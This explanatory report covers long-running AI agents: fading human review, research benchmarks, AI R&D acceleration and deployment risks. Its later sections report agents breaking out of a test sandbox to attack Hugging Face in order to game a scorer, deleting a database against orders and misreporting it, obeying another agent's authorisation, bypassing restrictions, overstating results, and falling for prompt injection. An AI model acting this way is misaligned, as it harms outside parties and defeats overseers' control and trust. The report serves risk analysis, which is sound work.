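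A person appeared to be involved in some way in about 73% of the actions. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both are probably too high, because Anthropic checked the ratings by hand and found that Claude had sometimes marked human involvement where there was none.

The study has several blind spots:

- It covers only Anthropic's models, and nearly half of the customers' actions were in software engineering.
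- The turn lengths come from interactive sessions, so a run that a script starts and restarts, like Carlini's, probably doesn't count.
- Anthropic saw customers' actions one at a time and couldn't join them into runs, which means it couldn't measure an unsupervised interval for them at all.
- A person might review the finished work somewhere that Anthropic can't see.
- Automatic approval doesn't reveal whether the user was watching the screen or had gone to lunch.

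More recent figures show heavier use. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, and reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Neither figure measures how long the agent works between checks. However, companies have begun selling models for jobs that last days since February, so the 45-minute figure is probably out of date for the most ambitious users, though the typical turn may still be short.

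### More code than reviewers can read

People can also check an agent's work after it has finished. In most software companies, a programmer submits changes as a pull request, which a colleague reads and approves before anyone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

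The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adopting AI, and with coworkers in the same month. They attribute a gain of roughly 1.5 times to adoption and continued use, but can't tell how much of the remaining increase came from AI. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

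Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviews with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and approvals without any comment stayed near half.

Because the total grew so much, the percentages alone don't show how the amount of unread code changed. This table applies them to a company that starts with 100 pull requests, so its figures are approximate.

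| What people did | Before, out of 100 | April 2026, out of 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number merged without any human review rose about ninefold.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier changes declined slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden rise in serious, obvious faults.

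It is much weaker evidence that the skipped review was unnecessary. Developers revert a change only if somebody notices a problem and traces it to that change. Undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to modify next year don't appear in the figures. He and colleagues also found that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold while new features rose 2.1-fold, but they couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. They regard the company as close to a best case for AI, with unlimited budgets for tools and many new projects.

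*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that review had also become less thorough in a wider sample of code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. For pull requests that did show traces of AI, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted code and 46% for other code.

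Reviewers increasingly use AI themselves. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and between 13% and 23% let it write comments on its own. An AI reviewer can catch real bugs, as it did for Bun, but a developer who relies on its explanation may approve a change without understanding it.

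### Why releases have grown less than code

If people are the slowest part of the process, faster coding should produce less finished software than expected. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier.

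The gains shrank at each stage from writing code to releasing it. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits and 150% more pull requests, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users install.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI's output and human effort are hard to substitute for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that one can't replace the other at all, like left and right shoes. For a single stage with equal weights, an assumption made here only for illustration, the formula is:

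Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

X is the code coming in, H is the human effort of reviewing and finishing it, and Y is the output. All three start at 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by only 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Doubling both doubles the output. The paper's model links several such stages, but it too implies that more code alone can't increase output indefinitely.

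The number of releases may understate the gain, since a team that publishes a new version every month might put more into each one. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four large app marketplaces. They found a moderate increase in new apps, but no increase in the use of new apps in the first three months after release. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data can't separate these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, where agents may be helping more.

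The company that He and colleagues studied avoided the bottleneck by merging more changes without human review. That raised its count of merged pull requests, but the count doesn't measure how much useful software customers received.

### Earned trust or too much to read

People may be checking agents' work less because they have good reason to trust it more. Anthropic's data on its own staff fit this explanation well. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Experienced users' higher interruption rate also suggests that many of them are still paying attention. If reviewers had correctly judged that most changes were safe to approve without close review, the revert rate would have stayed flat, as it did at He and colleagues' company.

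People may instead be checking less because they can't keep up. Approving 3,000 actions one by one is impractical even for someone who distrusts the agent, which may be why human involvement was lowest on complex tasks. Agents fail most on those tasks, so if checking depended only on trust, we would expect people to be more involved in them.

The growth of automatic approval also has more than one possible explanation. Some people may turn off Claude Code's approval prompts just because they are tedious. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the product before their 750th session, in which case the remaining users would look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

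For code review, the evidence favours the second explanation. If reviewers had come to trust AI, they would have relaxed mainly on AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, allowing for size, and found that people were about as likely to review the AI-written ones as the others and left about 9% more comments on them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that comments also became scarcer on code with no trace of AI, though some of that code probably did involve AI, which weakens the comparison. Still, overwork would explain both results better than growing confidence in agents. Interviews for *Level Up!* likewise suggest that the growing number of pull requests may be pushing developers to use AI for review.

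Both explanations can be true of the same person. Sumner had good reason to trust a million lines of code that had passed a million checks, and he couldn't have read them all anyway. The invented programmer couldn't read all the code either, but has no good reason to trust it until somebody shows that the tests are good.

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. To test whether its trust in that code is justified, a company could also have experienced engineers read a random sample of the unreviewed changes. If they found about as many faults as in reviewed code, the company would have a better reason to skip review than a shortage of reviewers.

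## Long research and analysis tasks

Sumner could trust a million lines of unread code because Bun already had about a million checks. Research projects rarely have comparable checks because researchers are looking for answers nobody has yet. Agents have done best on research questions whose answers a computer can verify.

### A cosmology program with a reference answer

Cosmologists use programs called Boltzmann solvers to predict the statistical properties of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes how an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new solver over a few days. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted the solver to be differentiable, meaning that it would also calculate how its predictions change when the inputs change slightly. With that information, researchers can find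 the inputs that best fit telescope data much faster. Specialists had already built differentiable solvers with some of the same features, but the work typically took them months or years.

Mishra-Sharma told the agent to test its work continually against CLASS, an established solver, and to get within 0.1% of CLASS's main results. That is about how closely CLASS agrees with CAMB, the other standard solver.

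The agent kept lab notes in a file, similar to the progress files in Anthropic's other designs. The notes included tables of accuracy at key points, so a person could tell without reading any code whether the errors were shrinking. Mishra-Sharma followed the agent's progress on a phone.

Carlini's 16 agents could fix separate bugs in the C compiler, but each step of a solver's calculation depends on the ones before it, so a small error in modelling the early universe changes everything that follows. Mishra-Sharma therefore thinks this kind of work suits a single agent, which can compare the solver's intermediate values with the reference program's to find where they diverge.

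The new solver agreed with CLASS to within 1%, a looser standard than the original 0.1%. Mishra-Sharma says that the solver isn't accurate enough in some regimes and isn't ready for production. For a while the agent tested only one set of cosmological inputs, so it could have missed any bug that appeared only with others. It also spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted instantly. According to Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), an earlier version of the post, the agent didn't run continuously and needed several restarts.

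Mishra-Sharma isn't a specialist in this area and couldn't have written the solver in a reasonable time. Comparing the solver with CLASS made up for much of that missing expertise, but only for the inputs that were compared.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026). The proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A mathematical proof covers every case, and a computer can check all of it.

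If all the agents ran the whole time, they did 880,000 agent-hours of work, or about a century. The full record is too long for anyone to read, but people can trust the theorem without reading it.

To use a proof checker such as Lean, someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core program checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions or earlier steps by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Agents may make many mistakes during a run, or invent a false result in the fortieth hour, but the program won't accept a proof that depends on these errors.

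The agents may make as many mistakes as on any other job, but a mistake in the final proof causes a visible failure instead of going unnoticed. The tests for the C compiler and for Bun could expose mistakes only in the cases they covered.

People still need to read the theorem's statement and definitions, and check that the proof relies on no extra assumptions. This is usually far less text than the proof, but a mistake there matters a great deal. In the Navier–Stokes result, for example, a reader who overlooked the outside force would think that OpenAI had proved something stronger. On 20 November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof without the force, produced with heavy help from AI (Tao 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*).

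A proof checker also can't establish who deserves credit. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. An accepted proof also doesn't show how 10,000 agents behaved on the company's computers while they were looking for it.

### Choosing experiments when there is a score

In AI research, a program can often score the result of an experiment, but it can't determine which experiments were worth running. Researchers call the ability to judge this "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of research taste by testing how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results once somebody else has chosen the problem.

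The benchmark has eight tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and making models resistant to hostile prompts. The model being tested describes each experiment in words. A separate agent, always based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result, so the tested model's coding ability matters little. Each attempt can use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for 40 hours.

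Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had the same limits and the same coding agent but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt was used as the baseline.

The main measure is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = chip time the expert needed / chip time the model needed

Each time is how long the expert or the model took to reach the lower of their two final scores. If the expert finished with a score of 70 after 40 hours and the model reached 70 after 20, the multiplier is 2.

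Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

Final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' about every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. Recent models seem to have improved more at reaching a good result quickly than at finding a much better one.

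The models also benefited from quick, reliable scores. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks and tested two models again. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the experts' results still came from the version with scores. But a drop is what one would expect, and much real research has no quick, reliable score.

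The best human experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether an improvement was real. They first repeated an experiment to measure how much its result varied, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments. An agent that mistakes noise for progress on the first day of a long run can spend the rest of the run building on that mistake.

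Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by novelty. The more successful ones usually combined or modified known techniques. None contained a major component that was new to the literature, but neither did the human experts' submissions.

### A method that agents had to invent

Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It chose a recent method developed by people, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Agents that had never seen this method had to find one that worked as well. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

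GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a test score by 20 points, GPT-5.6 Sol would have raised it by 3 points and Claude Fable 5 by less than half a point. Two newer models did better but still gained less than the human method. They already knew about that method, so their results don't show that they could have invented it.

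GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also overstated their results in their write-ups. For someone who plans to leave an agent alone for a week, this may be worse than the low scores. A failed run wastes some money and time, and a researcher who believes the overstated write-up may also base the next project on it.

### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research tasks with no score to improve. They had an agent write its own paper on the main research questions from each of two papers. Those papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would grade submissions to a leading conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

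One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables no longer resemble the data it is suited to. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own model use, additional credits for renting chips and full web access.

The authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They thought the experiments were poorly justified and the writing very hard to follow. One objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

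The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The researchers still had to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

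The agents made their worst decisions early. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after testing them on small handmade or artificial datasets, and neither fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The agents also had good criticism from a separate agent, which reviewed each draft without seeing how it was made and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same problems as the human experts, though it mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they didn't discard their work. In Anthropic's experiments with building applications, an evaluator could point to a button that didn't work, and the builder could fix it. When the criticism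 is that a study rests on the wrong data, the author may have to throw away days of work.

The agents were still honest about their failures. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents repeatedly dropped attractive claims that their experiments didn't support. In Epoch AI's test, by contrast, the write-ups were overstated. The repeated critical reviews in Kirgis and colleagues' study may have helped, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

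Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, though, because the reviewing agent made many of the same objections. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and saw nearly all the same failures.

### Why one model can match experts and still fail

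The three tests asked for different things:

| Test | What the agent had to do | How the researchers judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Choose experiments to improve a known score | Chip time compared with the best expert's | 2.3 times as efficient |
| Owen and Bye | Invent a training method | Gain compared with that of a published method | 15% and 2% of the gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open research question and write a paper | Grades from the authors of the original papers | Both papers rejected |

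Newer models did better, but that can't be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote both rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84 (interval 0.45 to 1.78) in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, so it was roughly level with the best expert when it had a score to improve. Without a score, it had to decide what would count as a good answer and when to abandon an approach, and it did both badly.

The studies also used different human baselines. Jaffe and Sherburn's experts had the same 40 hours of chip time as the models. Epoch AI compared its agents with a published success, but most human attempts to invent a training method presumably don't produce one. The researchers who graded the agents' papers had spent months on their own papers. A good researcher with only six days might also have had a paper rejected, but would probably have used more of the budget.

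The findings about novelty are also consistent. Even the best submissions in Jaffe and Sherburn's test only combined or modified known techniques, so it isn't surprising that agents struggled when Epoch AI required a new one.

### Analysis that people have to judge

METR's November update includes research tasks that require a lot of judgment, such as designing an evaluation and scoring philosophical arguments. Models did worse on these than on coding and optimisation, where they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on the judgment-heavy tasks.

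Progress on such tasks is also hard to measure. If an agent rates an argument as weak and a philosopher rates it as strong, no program can determine which is right. METR can compare the agent with several experts, but if the experts disagree, even an excellent agent can't match them all.

The same problem affects ordinary reports. Suppose an agent spends two days on a 60-page report about whether a city should replace its buses with trams. An official can check the passenger numbers against their sources in an afternoon. But the official would need to know a lot about transport, or redo much of the research, to notice that the agent left out the strongest objection or relied throughout on a bad assumption it made in the first hour.

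There is less evidence about long analysis tasks outside AI research. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on complete freelance projects, including data analysis, architecture, video and web applications. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 achieved the 16.1% rate, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

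This is rapid improvement, but the best model still failed five out of six projects. The index isn't a very good guide to how well models write reports, because a model that analyses data well may be bad at animation. Hong's test on Epoch AI's own work, in which every model fell short, is probably a better guide.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

An agent that can't do a whole research project may still save researchers a lot of time. METR therefore studied how quickly Anthropic's models are improving, and how much of that improvement is due to AI. From mid-August to late October 2026, its staff reviewed the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to do this while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR accepted no payment but received free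 use of Anthropic's models.

The main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, including those of unreleased Anthropic models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% CI: 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

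Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump, Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The unreleased internal models make that explanation much less plausible.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training isn't the explanation, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

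Outsiders can't properly check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions and to disclose when they depended on redacted material, which makes the report much more useful than a company's unsupported claim. Readers can examine some of the evidence that progress has sped up, but they have to trust METR about why.

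The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks. Epoch AI separately found acceleration on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. Progress in the kind of judgment that Kirgis and colleagues tested may not have doubled.

### How faster research could speed up later models

Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, researchers' own work must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

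Models improve through both better methods and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute half of all progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, it still contributes 0.5 of the old total, so better methods have to contribute 1.5, three times as much as before, to double overall progress. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and its causes.

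Finding better methods requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula that treats the two as equally important:

M = √(L × E)

If the computing power for experiments (E) stays the same, doubling the rate at which methods improve (M) takes four times as much research work (L), and tripling it takes nine times as much. New methods also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate of the factor today is about ten. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

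The formula also shows why choosing better experiments could matter so much. An agent with a compute multiplier of 2.3 gets as much from its experiments as if it had 2.3 times the chip time. If that held at the scale of a frontier company, M would rise by a factor of √2.3, or about 1.5, without new chips. But Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks each used a single chip, so it is very uncertain whether the multiplier would hold at that scale.

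Other estimates start from the amount of code. Anthropic reported merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, but notes that others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that releases grew far less than code, which is a reason to doubt this assumption.

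If a model speeds up research, its successor arrives sooner, and the successor may speed up research even more. Some of this is already happening. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from fairly loose instructions. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of it in the 81-page system card.

In June Anthropic said that AI systems couldn't yet design their own successors without human help, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of work. But counting decisions can be misleading. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study made many sound decisions over six days, but a few bad ones in the first ten hours caused most of the damage. If people at Anthropic make the few decisions that matter most, agents could greatly speed up its research without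 being able to do it alone.

Cotra warns that simply extending the trend, with each acceleration feeding the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that models get better at choosing experiments in large-scale research as quickly as they do on small tasks that are scored quickly.

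Today's agents are already well suited to AI research if companies can keep improving models by pursuing scores that a program can calculate. But progress may slow if the next advances require new methods, or researchers who recognise that a whole approach is wrong. In that case, Epoch AI's test and the two rejected papers are better evidence of what agents can contribute.

The faster models improve, the sooner any assessment of them goes out of date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. At twice the old pace, models would improve as much in that time as they used to in nearly eight months.

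## How longer runs change the risks of deployment

The worst outcome considered so far for the hypothetical weekend job is a bad program. An agent that can reach live systems can also do harm while it works, even if the program turns out well.

### One chance in a million, many times over

Suppose each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm, such as wiping a customer database. If q is that chance, n is the number of actions in a run and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action is:

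P(harm) = 1 − (1 − q)^n ≈ nq

If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of doing serious harm, the 3,000 actions of the weekend job carry a total risk of about 0.3%, which the programmer might well accept. But if customers start 10,000 such runs a day, the agents will take 30 million actions daily, and about 30 of those will do serious harm. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any small rate.

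The average would be 30 incidents a day whether or not the actions were independent, but independence affects how much the count varies from day to day. If the actions were independent, the count would fall between 20 and 40 on about 95% of days, and the company could plan for it.

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they also have the same flaws. Suppose a company does 10,000 runs a day, and the model goes wrong only in one unusual situation, which arises on one day in 100 and causes harm in 3,000 of that day's runs. That averages 30 harmful runs a day, but the company has a 55% chance of going two months without any. Somebody who judged the model by those two months would think it was very safe.

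Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a small case of this kind. A fictional company in a hacking test happened to have the same name as a real one, and the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs. It eventually recognised in each run that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

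Behavior that is very rare on average can therefore be very common in particular circumstances. When Anthropic later simulated another of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

### Two ordinary accidents

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked an agent to connect to a desktop computer on his home network, then walked away. About ten minutes later, the agent had connected and gone on to upgrade the computer's operating system, which he hadn't requested. Shlegeris was amused and let it continue, but afterwards the computer wouldn't start. The agent could run commands without approval, and Shlegeris hadn't told it to stop once it was connected.

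In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent made by Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent to do nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it. Replit responded by separating the development database from the live one.

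Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes, but the software still allowed it to. Neither accident required a run of many hours, since an agent can delete a database with one command. The weekend programmer could prevent this kind of damage by giving the agent a copy of the program on a machine that can't reach the bank's live systems.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

A much more serious incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Its agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An unreleased research model that lacked the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products did most of this.

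Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 agents that had communicated through an unauthorised channel. These agents had sent 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face dated the attack to 9–13 July and counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The agents still reached dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

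The agents seem to have been trying mainly to get a better test score. They had quickly found a way to produce answers without solving the problems, but they expected the scoring program to reject such answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't make the check they expected, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

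The exposure calculation would have been a poor guide to this incident even with an accurate value for q. After one agent found a way in, hundreds of others used it within hours, so each harmful action made further ones more likely.

### Days or months before anyone notices

OpenAI learned about the break-in a week after it happened. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and OpenAI connected them to the attack on 20 July.

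One of OpenAI's teams had already seen agents using the unauthorised channel and reaching the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced it to the channel but decided they didn't need to stop the test. Detection alone would not have been enough, because somebody also had to understand what the alert meant and have good reason to act on it.

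Even after a quick alert, staff can take hours to stop a run. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report that OpenAI's monitoring flagged another escape within 15 minutes on 20 September, but that staff did not stop the training run by hand until two and a half hours later.

Anthropic took months to find its incidents. The earliest of the three it disclosed in July dated from April, and it found them only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search its records. In August it found a fourth, from January. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so shortening them would hardly have reduced the delay. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected by the first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

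Finding a problem quickly helps much less if nobody can undo the damage. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public site for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside websites. According to Parekh, OpenAI has worked to remove most of them but said it couldn't notify the users.

A sensible compromise is to require approval only for actions that can't be undone. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic's study of ordinary use suggests, the weekend agent would ask for approval about once every 75 minutes. The programmer could manage that on a working day, but over a weekend the harness would have to block such actions or make the agent wait.

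### Access that grows during a run

An agent may gain access to far more during a long run than it had at the start. It might find a database password in a configuration file during the third hour and still have it in the thirtieth. OpenAI gives a minor example from its internal use of a long-running model. When something the model had been using disappeared, it began looking through its user's other machines. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines, without good reason.

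A simple calculation shows why this makes length matter more. Suppose each action adds the same amount, k, to the damage that a later mistake could do. With a chance q of a mistake on each action, the expected damage D over a run of n actions is approximately:

D ≈ ½ k q n²

If an agent gains access at a steady rate during a run, and the expected damage from each action is proportional to the access gained so far, one run of 3,000 actions does ten times as much expected damage as ten runs of 300 that each start with fresh permissions. Agents don't gain access this steadily, but the comparison is still a good argument for passwords and access keys that expire during a long run.

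Approving actions one at a time may not catch the problem, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reviews the whole run so far and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

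### Instructions from outside

On a longer run, an agent usually also reads more text from people other than its user. In an attack called prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in a web page, email or file in the hope that an agent will obey them. If one page in 10,000 contained such an instruction and the agent obeyed one in 20 of them, reading 2,000 pages would carry a 1% risk of obeying one. But attackers can choose to put their instructions where thousands of agents will look, and copies of the same model are likely to respond in the same way.

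Text that an agent reads during a run can lead it to disobey its user even when the text isn't hostile. OpenAI asked its long-running model to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post the results only in the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions said to submit results publicly, and the model followed those instead, after spending an hour getting past a restriction. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen it and built on its ideas.

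Agents can also take instructions from one another. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated because its task didn't cover real outside systems. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents.

The weekend agent would be fairly safe from hostile text if it could read only the old program and its tests. It would be much more exposed with access to a web browser and the programmer's email, even on a shorter run.

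### Tasks that can't be done as set

While earlier OpenAI models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, the long-running model often kept trying. Customers want this persistence when the obstacle is a difficult bug, but it is dangerous when the only remaining way to finish is one the user wouldn't allow.

ExploitGym, the benchmark that led to the Hugging Face attack, had 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some of those may be unsolvable. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their unauthorised channel during the incident were among those 198. It also found that some agents tried riskier approaches as they spent more effort on reasoning. Harder tasks also take more effort, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from the extra effort and how much from the difficulty.

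METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes a similar pattern across companies. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permitted limits to complete the work, or to appear to have completed it. These agents mostly seem to have been trying too hard to finish an assignment. METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

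A short run may end before the agent runs out of legitimate ideas, but in a long run on an impossible task, the agent spends most of its time with none left. Some harness features that prevent agents from stopping early probably make this worse, such as the plugin that sends Claude Code back to work whenever it tries to quit. In the January incident at Anthropic, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

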